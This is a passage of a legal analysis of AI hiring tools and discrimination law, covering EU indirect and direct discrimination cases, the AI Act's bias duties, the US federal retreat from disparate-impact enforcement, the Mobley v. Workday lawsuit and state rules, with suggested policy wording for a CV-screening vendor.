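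The vendor's records matter most for showing that a test is job-related. The employer needs evidence that higher scores go with better work in the job it is filling. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. A vendor that validates its model against managers' ratings is open to the same criticism, and a study of graduate recruits is weak evidence for an employer hiring warehouse staff. How hard a company must look for a less discriminatory alternative is disputed.

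### The European test for indirect discrimination

The EU's equality directives set nearly the same test as the UK's Equality Act. Under the directives, a neutral practice that puts one group at a "particular disadvantage" is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The Equality Act requires the means to be "proportionate".

Neither these laws nor the cases set a numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule requiring two years' service before workers could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this gap was enough by itself, but added that a smaller one could count if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large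 enough but upheld the rule as justified.

A British case succeeded on far smaller numbers. London Underground introduced new shifts for train operators that all 2,023 men and 20 of the 21 women could work. The remaining woman, Susan Edwards, was a single mother. In 1998 the Court of Appeal upheld a tribunal's finding that the shifts indirectly discriminated against women. The proportion of women who could work the shifts was 95% of the proportion of men, and a statistician would have given little weight to a significance test that depended on one person. The tribunal relied partly on common knowledge that women are more likely than men to bring up children alone.

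More recent cases concern algorithms directly. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes 2025 decisions by the Dutch and French equality bodies that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. In France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta compared this with a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. Gaps that large can be judged without a threshold, but for smaller ones, such as 276 and 234, a lawyer can only estimate the risk.

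In European law, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must also prove that there was none. The rule grew out of a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which paid men on average 6.85% more than women in the same grades. Danfoss paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and employees could not tell how these affected their pay. The Court of Justice held that where a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

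This applies to a CV model that nobody at the employer can explain. A rejected woman who obtains the figures of 300 and 210 would have a good argument that the employer must now justify the model.

Getting the figures is harder. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin with a Russian engineering degree, applied twice for the same German job and got no interview and no reasons. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose any information among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination.

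Finally, the employer has to justify the practice. Finding people who can do the job is a legitimate aim, but the model must help with that, and the employer must not have a less harmful way of achieving it. The career-gap rule from the first section rejects almost everyone with a long gap in their work history. Even if both used the same software, an airline hiring pilots could explain why recent practice matters, while a clothes shop hiring cashiers would struggle to.

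### When a proxy makes the discrimination direct

If a court classifies a case as direct discrimination, the employer usually can't justify the model. Except in age cases, European law accepts few justifications beyond genuine occupational requirements, such as requiring that a counsellor for rape victims be a woman. The claimant also doesn't need group statistics. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the court treats the use of a proxy as direct discrimination.

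Some proxies match the protected attribute exactly. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council meant to help pensioners, because pensionable age differed by sex.

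*CHEZ* (2015) concerned a looser proxy, a neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said that people in the district tampered with meters. The Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. If the reasons were different, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, which the Court said does not require the disadvantage to be serious or obvious.

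Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination under existing law, whereas most writers on AI have assumed that biased models fall under indirect discrimination. The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. According to a 2018 Reuters report, it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Such a model uses a criterion close to sex itself, without anyone having to intend it. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* also discusses models trained on managers' decisions that were influenced by sex.

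The objection is that a model does not have reasons in the way a manager does, and it applies the same weights to everyone. If every feature correlated with sex counted as a disguised form of sex, no separate category of indirect discrimination would remain. This objection is persuasive for career gaps, which 10% of the men in the example also have. It is much weaker for "women's chess club", or for a gap that the CV labels as maternity leave. European courts have not settled how to treat the intermediate case of a model that combines first names, sports and part-time work, and in effect infers most applicants' sex.

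Engineers can test a model by deleting the word "women's" from a CV, or relabelling maternity leave as time spent working, and checking whether the score changes. If it does, the company should fix the model even if its ratio passes under clause 2, because passing would be no defence. US law also treats the deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment, but an accidental proxy normally leads only to a disparate-impact claim.

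### Can a formula capture European equality law?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that the European approach, which it calls "contextual equality", cannot be automated. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts, and legislators deliberately left them this freedom. A company that fixes a metric and a threshold in code makes those decisions itself, in advance and for every case.

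However, Wachter and colleagues also see a danger in leaving the choice of metric open, because designers could pick whichever one makes their system look fairest. Victims are also unlikely to notice discrimination by a model, as they would an interviewer's insult, because they have no other scores to compare theirs with. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as a standard statistic for courts and companies to start from.

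The unconditional version compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones. In the example, women are 790 of the 1,490 rejected applicants (53.0%) and 210 of the 510 shortlisted (41.2%), a disparity of 11.8 percentage points. The conditional version sorts applicants into comparable groups, calculates the disparity within each, and averages the results, weighted by size:

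CDD = Σ (nᵢ ÷ n) × (women's share of the rejected in group i − women's share of the shortlisted in group i)

The sorting can change the result completely. Suppose the 2,000 applicants wanted two kinds of job, and the office jobs had far fewer vacancies per applicant:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 35% of 800 = 280 | 35% of 440 = 154 |
| Office jobs | 10% of 200 = 20 | 10% of 560 = 56 |
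| Shortlisted | 300 | 210 |

Within each kind of job, men and women have the same selection rate, so CDD is zero. The pooled ratio is 0.70 because more women applied for the jobs that were harder to get. Most judges would probably accept this explanation, and clause 2 should not have pooled the jobs.

If the applicants in the career-gap example are grouped by whether they have a gap, men and women again have the same selection rate within each group, so conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is zero. This time the result is worthless as a defence, because grouping by career gap assumes that the model is allowed to penalise career gaps, which is what the claimant disputes. CDD gives a sensible answer only after someone has decided which differences between applicants can legitimately affect selection.

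That is a limit on CDD, though it also supports the larger argument that judgement comes first. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that fairness metrics and the Court's reasoning both rest on moral assumptions that usually remain unstated. Another, more practical reply is that engineers have release dates, and a company without a threshold may ship whatever it has. Amazon has since built CDD into SageMaker Clarify, its software for testing models, so it is at least easy to compute. The sample company could use CDD as evidence, provided counsel approves the sorting variables and records the reasons.

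### What the AI Act adds

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias before anyone complains. Under paragraph 2(f), they must examine their training, validation and testing data for the kinds of bias named in Article 4a, including bias likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Paragraph 2(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. Because the quoted phrase brings the tests for direct and indirect discrimination into product regulation, an engineer checking a data set now has to predict how a court would view the model's effects.

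Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that the Act does not define "bias" and that researchers have no agreed definition either. Paragraph 2(f) concerns a system's input data, whereas nearly all fairness metrics in computer science measure outputs. The Act explicitly regulates biased outputs only for systems that keep learning after release and could train on their own mistakes. Meding concludes that ordinary equality law continues to govern the outputs of all other systems.

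The gap is probably narrower in practice than the text of the law suggests. A provider can hardly tell whether its data is likely to lead to discrimination without training a model and looking at whom it selects. The Act also requires providers to document the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". If counsel read Article 10 as covering only inputs, the company could skip testing whom the model selects, but it would then have no test results to use in answering its first equality claim.

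The more serious difficulty is that the provider doesn't know which jobs its system will be used to fill. Whether a disadvantage is justified depends on the job, such as pilot or cashier, and Meding warns that testing by the provider alone may not suit the setting where the system is used. The provider can partly address this by stating which jobs it has tested the system for.

A vendor that builds on another company's language model may never see the training data it is supposed to examine. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for recruitment systems, including questions on adverse impact and proxy variables. They found that a provider using someone else's general-purpose model can lack the information to answer such questions.

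### The unfinished standard on bias

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details of the AI Act. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), written for national equality bodies, explains that companies may ignore these standards, but a provider that follows a "harmonised" one is presumed to comply with the Act. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue for indirect discrimination, and the employer would still have to justify the model.

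The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary published by Germany's standards institute, DIN, includes bias from design choices in the algorithm as well as bias in data, so the standard will cover more than a literal reading of Article 10. The summary also refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which leaves companies a good deal of discretion over what counts as unwanted bias.

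According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to identify groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age, disability, language and social origin. Providers choose and justify a metric for each risk, set their tolerances before testing, and record everything in a "bias profile". The draft requires them to test the system's output but only recommends testing its effects in the real world.

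The draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every metric at once. A short formula shows why:

false positive rate = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − v) ÷ v) × t

Here b is the share of a group that is capable of doing the job, v is the share of its shortlisted members who are capable, and t is the share of its capable members whom the model shortlists. In the first section's example, v was 80% and t was 60% for both sexes, but 40% of the men and 28% of the women were capable. The formula gives false positive rates of 10% for men and about 6% for women. As long as b differs between the groups, an imperfect model cannot make v, t and the false positive rate all equal, so the company has to choose which difference to accept.

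Napolitano adds that under the draft a provider has to show that a system is acceptable, rather than presume it is until someone proves otherwise, which changes the statistical test. Suppose the company tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. The release that shortlisted 276 men and 234 women has a measured gap of 4.2 points, but with that many applicants the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7.4, so the company has not shown that the release is acceptable. For a small employer that shortlists 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the true gap could plausibly be as large as about 42 points. An ordinary significance test would have cleared this employer for lack of evidence, but under the draft's test it would need to collect more data.

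Napolitano's main criticism is that outsiders will not see any of these choices, because the bias profile goes only to the authorities and most providers of hiring systems assess themselves. The drafting has also been hard to follow. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

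The standard may be late. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, trade unions commented on a working draft circulated in March, and public comment opened only in October. Following the finished standard creates no presumption of conformity until the EU's Official Journal cites it. So far the Journal has cited only the standard on quality management, on 14 October. In the meantime, companies can consult ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias. *Standardised bias* points out that it carries less weight because it is not a standard.

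The sample company has until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. The later date does not apply to vendors of CV software.

### A better clause 2

Counsel could replace the single threshold with something like this:

Before testing, the company records which groups and types of job it will compare and what gap it will tolerate. At each release it reports, for each type of job, the selection rates, impact ratios, number of people missing from the shortlist and statistical uncertainty. It investigates any ratio below 0.80, any gap of two standard errors or more, and any smaller gap that recurs in three releases in a row. It also investigates any feature that closely tracks a protected attribute, regardless of the ratios.

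The three-release rule is based on the idea of a persistent gap in *Seymour-Smith*, though the number three is a choice. The clause will produce false alarms. If the company makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no true gaps, the chance that at least one comparison reaches two standard errors is about 60%. A bad result therefore leads to an investigation, not immediate retraining of the model.

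## Which duties still bind companies in the United States?

Nearly all of these duties still bind companies, although federal agencies no longer enforce some of them. Since April 2025 the government has been retreating from disparate-impact liability. It can delete its own regulations and drop its own cases, but it cannot repeal an act of Congress, overrule the Supreme Court or stop a rejected applicant from suing. The ban on disparate treatment has not changed.

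### What an executive order can change

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) presents disparate-impact liability as unconstitutional, on the grounds that it pushes companies to rebalance their results by race. That is a fair worry about a company that fills quotas to avoid lawsuits, but it fits the classic cases less well. After *Griggs*, Duke Power could comply by dropping its diploma requirement for everyone, without counting anyone by race.

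The order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. It also pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift consent decrees (court-approved settlements of earlier cases), according to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups. But an executive order binds agencies, not judges, so its effect on each statute depends on where the disparate-impact rule comes from.

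| Federal law | Source of the disparate-impact rule | What agencies have done | Can private people still sue over effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI (programs with federal money) | Agency regulations | The Justice Department deleted its rule | No, and they could not before |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Regulation B and, arguably, the statute | The CFPB deleted the test | Only if courts read the statute as the old rule did |
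| Fair Housing Act | A 2015 Supreme Court ruling | The housing department proposed deleting its rule | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | A 2005 Supreme Court ruling | Low priority | Employees can; courts disagree about applicants |
| Title VII (employment) | Text that Congress added in 1991 | Low priority | Yes |

Title VI covers most universities and hospitals. Its disparate-impact rule existed only in regulations, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue to enforce them. As Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025) explains, the President revoked earlier approvals of the Justice Department's regulations and told the attorney general to start repealing them. The department repealed them in December 2025, which ended the rule for its own grants because only the government could enforce it.

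In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation, but a tenant who loses an apartment because of a screening algorithm can sue under the Act with or without that regulation.

### The consumer finance bureau's new Regulation B

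The CFPB published its new version of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the bureau removed the "effects test" (the rule's name for disparate impact), narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricted special-purpose credit programs, which offer credit on special terms to groups that have trouble getting it.

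The bureau bases its argument against the effects test on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. Title VII, by contrast, forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and courts have read similar words in other statutes as covering effects. The bureau adds, in passages quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*, that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied solely on legislative history to find an effects test in the Act.

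Critics reply that the bureau is overturning a settled reading. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) counts 50 years of support from Congress, courts and regulators, including the bureau itself under three earlier administrations. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the text as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Congress has amended the Act several times since 1977 and never removed the test. That is a better argument than the number of comments, which has little bearing on what the statute means, although judges tend to treat congressional silence as weak evidence.

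In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Courts will therefore have to decide for themselves what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means, without deferring to either the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule or its old one. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether they will side with the bureau.

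Two lawsuits challenge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's revised rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two nonprofit organisations and two private companies filed the first on 27 May 2026 in the District of Columbia. The companies are BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and the software developer SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Both could lose business if lenders stop testing for discrimination, which gives them an injury to show the court but also a financial interest in the result. The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act and beyond the bureau's powers. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director.

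The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case against all three changes. For example, the old rule on discouragement had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping branches and marketing out of Black neighbourhoods. Neither court seems to have ruled by early December.

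The bureau may have a stronger legal case on special-purpose programs, because Congress allowed for-profit lenders to run them only under standards that the regulator sets. These lenders can no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex, and they face new conditions if they select by religion, age or marital status, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The plaintiffs can still argue that the power to set standards does not include the power to abolish the programs that mattered most. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer special-purpose programs, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

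For a company that sells credit-scoring models, the effect of the CFPB's final rule depends on the type of loan. Mortgages remain exposed to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) predicts the biggest changes in credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business credit. A lender that stops testing its credit card model for disparate impact is partly protected, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects anyone who follows the bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This protection does not cover claims under state law or claims of disparate treatment.

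At least some lenders kept testing for disparate impact because they feared examiners. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau dropped disparate impact from its examinations before the rule appeared. Some lenders will probably test less, even where a private plaintiff or a state could still bring a claim.

### Why Title VII is different

The sample company screens job applicants, so Title VII matters more to it than anything discussed above. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into that statute in 1991, and only Congress can repeal it. The Supreme Court could hold the provision unconstitutional, but it has never ruled on the question.

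Anyone who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC. In September 2025 the agency decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges. Closing a charge doesn't end the claim, because the agency issues a letter that allows the person to go to court. But the applicant loses an investigator who could demand the employer's selection records before any lawsuit, which matters when the applicant has only a rejection email.

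The agency's retreat has changed less for AI than one might expect. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. It did file a brief supporting the plaintiff in the leading private case, but the guidance it cited there is no longer on its website, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

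The four-fifths rule may disappear too. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. The Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, but DLA Piper's *EEOC withdraws affirmative action guidance under Title VII* advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact. That advice is sound because Title VII would remain in force without the guidelines. The company can keep 80% as its trigger for an investigation but should stop calling it the federal standard.

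The EEOC has also moved against measures that favour a group. On 29 June 2026 it rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, and employers can no longer defend actions taken from 6 July onwards by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce demographic reporting requirements* advises employers to keep preparing the reports for now, partly because several states require similar ones.

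### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit filed in 2023 tests how these duties apply to software vendors. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's recruiting software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor of hiring software, rather than the employers that turned him down, so he needed a theory that makes a vendor liable. Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent because they had delegated part of hiring to its software. She rejected a separate theory that Workday is an employment agency.

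The agent theory does not cover a vendor whose software only applies criteria that the employer chose, as Lin repeated in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. If an employer tells the sample company's product to reject anyone without a driving licence, the employer has made that choice, but if the model scores each CV on patterns it learned in training, the vendor has helped to decide who gets an interview.

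Leaving the final decision to the employer gives a vendor little protection at this stage. Workday argued that its tools do not recommend anyone and that its AI cannot reject an applicant without the employer's participation. Lin answered that taking part in a decision is broader than making it, so a "low" match score that reaches a recruiter could count as a denied recommendation. Employers remain liable for their own selection practices, whoever wrote the software.

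In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which people must opt in to join. She let the plaintiffs notify anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and had been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its platform in that period. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. Workday also said it had no record of applicants' ages, but Lin expected the parties to identify older applicants from data such as their graduation year. The sample policy doesn't measure age, but a plaintiff's expert could estimate it from the same CVs.

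The approval did not resolve whether job applicants can bring the age claim. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age statute lets only employees, not applicants, sue over disparate impact. The appeals court that covers San Francisco has not ruled on the question.

On 22 June 2026 Lin widened the case by rejecting Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. She held that it can, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she called the company's position "odd" because it would apparently expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of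 other countries. If the sample company has its head office in California, a rejected applicant in Dallas may be able to use California law against it.

She also allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. The career-gap rule in the first section could face the same claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars selection criteria that tend to screen out even one person with a disability, unless the employer can justify them, so a good impact ratio is little defence.

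Workday denies the allegations and says its technology looks only at qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it filed two requests, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' motion to represent classes of applicants by race, sex, age and disability. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, so that each would have to sue alone. Few would do so, because statistical experts are expensive.

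Workday has some strong arguments. The challenged features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each customer turns them on and configures them itself. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. An applicant who cannot show that an AI feature ever scored her has no claim against the vendor.

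Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That argument is weaker than it looks because most applications fail with or without the feature. Suppose employers without the feature interview 6% of older applicants and employers with it interview 3%. An older applicant who sent 100 applications to each group would be rejected or hear nothing about 94 times from the first and 97 times from the second. The applicant would be unlikely to notice the difference, although the feature had halved their chance of an interview. Detecting such an effect requires selection rates by age, which nobody in the case has yet.

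Workday's public summary of its bias tests on the Spotlight feature covers sex and race, so it does not help either side on age. The plaintiffs have also sought Workday's confidential tests, which raises questions of legal privilege. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### States and cities that disagree

While the federal government withdrew, several states added their own rules. On 17 September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable and that they will enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Other states have moved closer to the federal government's position.

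| Place | In force | What counts | Notable duty or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | Intent or effects | Bias testing, or the lack of it, is evidence |
| Illinois (HB 3773) | 1 January 2026 | Effects | Employers must disclose their use of AI |
| New Jersey | 15 December 2025 | Effects | Covers jobs, housing and lending |
| New York City (Local Law 144) | Enforced since July 2023 | No limit on disparities | Yearly independent audit, with published results |
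| Connecticut (SB 5) | 1 October 2026 | Existing discrimination law | Use of AI is no defence |
| Texas (HB 149) | 1 January 2026 | Intent | Effects alone do not prove intent |

California gives companies the clearest reason to test for bias. Under its employment regulations, a court may consider whether a company tested, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the company did about it. The sample company's 0.70 result would therefore count against it if it shipped the release unchanged, but in its favour if it investigated and fixed the cause. Under the state's privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in hiring must explain this to applicants beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

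Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes. The ZIP code ban is aimed at selection, but the usual method of estimating ethnicity relies on applicants' addresses. A company testing for bias in Illinois would therefore be wise to keep such estimates separate from its hiring model or avoid them altogether.

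New Jersey's rule is the broadest, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to the association's complaint, as described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), a claimant can rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that lenders could protect themselves only by making race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

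Suppose that 50 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are Black and that the model shortlists 30% of every group. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet only 5% of the shortlist is Black. If Black people make up 15% of the local workforce, census figures would show a shortfall that no change to the model's scoring could remove. That supports the association. But federal law also has precedent for using general statistics. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court used national figures to find that Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards would exclude about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. It reasoned that small women might never have applied. Census figures make sense when a published requirement discourages people from applying, but much less sense for a score that applicants can't see.

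In the New Jersey suit, the association asks for at least an exemption for housing and home lending. If it wins only that exemption, the rule would still apply to employers.

New York City requires an independent audit and publication of the results but sets no maximum gap. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could use that figure as evidence against the employer. The law doesn't require auditors to test for age or disability. Its method can also make a tool look fairer than it is in use. If a tool only scores applicants and leaves the cutoff to the employer, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and 30% of men and 21% of women score above the shortlisting cutoff. About 56% of men and 44% of women would then score above the median.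 The published ratio of women's rate to men's would be 0.80, but the ratio on the actual shortlist would be 0.70.

Penalties in the city can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller criticised it in a December 2025 audit, which found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. Mills also calls Connecticut's new ban on blaming AI the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. That seems overstated, because courts were already unlikely to accept blaming the software as a defence.

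Texas forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Companies in Texas still have to comply with the Texas Labor Code's separate disparate-impact provision for employment, which the AI law left in place, and with Title VII, which is federal law.

### Can Washington override the states?

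On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and claimed that the law might force AI models to produce false results. The AI company xAI later sued over that law.

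An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and as of early December 2026 no general federal statute displacing state laws on AI discrimination seems to be in force. If Congress passed one, it might still exempt laws that apply to everybody. California's employment regulations would have a good claim to that exemption because they apply ordinary discrimination law to automated tools, but New York City's audit law would have a poor claim because it covers only automated tools.

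The earlier order, Executive Order 14281, also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. That is hard to argue in employment, because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws except where they require or permit something Title VII itself forbids. A state may therefore go further than Congress in banning harmful effects, but may not order an employer to choose applicants by race. So the Justice Department, like the mortgage bankers, has to argue that a duty to avoid disparities amounts in practice to a duty to count by race.

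### One policy for states that disagree

Writing a separate fairness policy for each state works badly. The same model serves applicants everywhere, and after the June ruling in Workday's case, California law may also apply to a Californian vendor in the other 49 states. A weaker policy for Texas would mostly create a document that a plaintiff could compare with the stronger one.

State laws also conflict less than the table suggests. Texas lets companies measure disparities but does not treat them as proof of intent. A company can therefore run California's tests everywhere without breaking Texas law.

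Correcting a disparity can create legal risk. In California, a file showing that the company found a ratio of 0.70 and responded is good evidence in its favor. But if the company responded by lowering the cutoff for women, a Texas prosecutor or the man who scored 68 could use the same file as evidence that it decided to treat men worse because of their sex. Shipping a model despite a known gap does not by itself show intent to discriminate, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intent means acting because of a harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The company still faces disparate-impact claims, however.

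According to the mortgage bankers' complaint, New Jersey's rule accepts an interest in diversity as a justification for a practice that causes a disparity. Counsel could misread this as permission to select by race, but federal law would override any such permission.

So the policy can apply one test nationwide, limit repairs by the strictest federal reading, and move whatever really differs between states into a schedule. Counsel might write:

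> The company uses the same tests on every release sold in the United States to look for differences by sex, race, ethnicity and age, and reviews features that may disadvantage disabled applicants. It records its findings and what it did about them. No one may change a score, a cutoff or a model because of a protected attribute without counsel's written approval. A schedule lists the notices, audits and records that each state or city requires, and counsel updates it every three months.

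Someone needs to be responsible for updating the schedule, because it goes out of date quickly. A version from September 2026 would already lack Connecticut's ban on blaming AI, and by New Year it would also lack California's new notices to applicants.

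## Does US law let developers use race or sex to correct a model?

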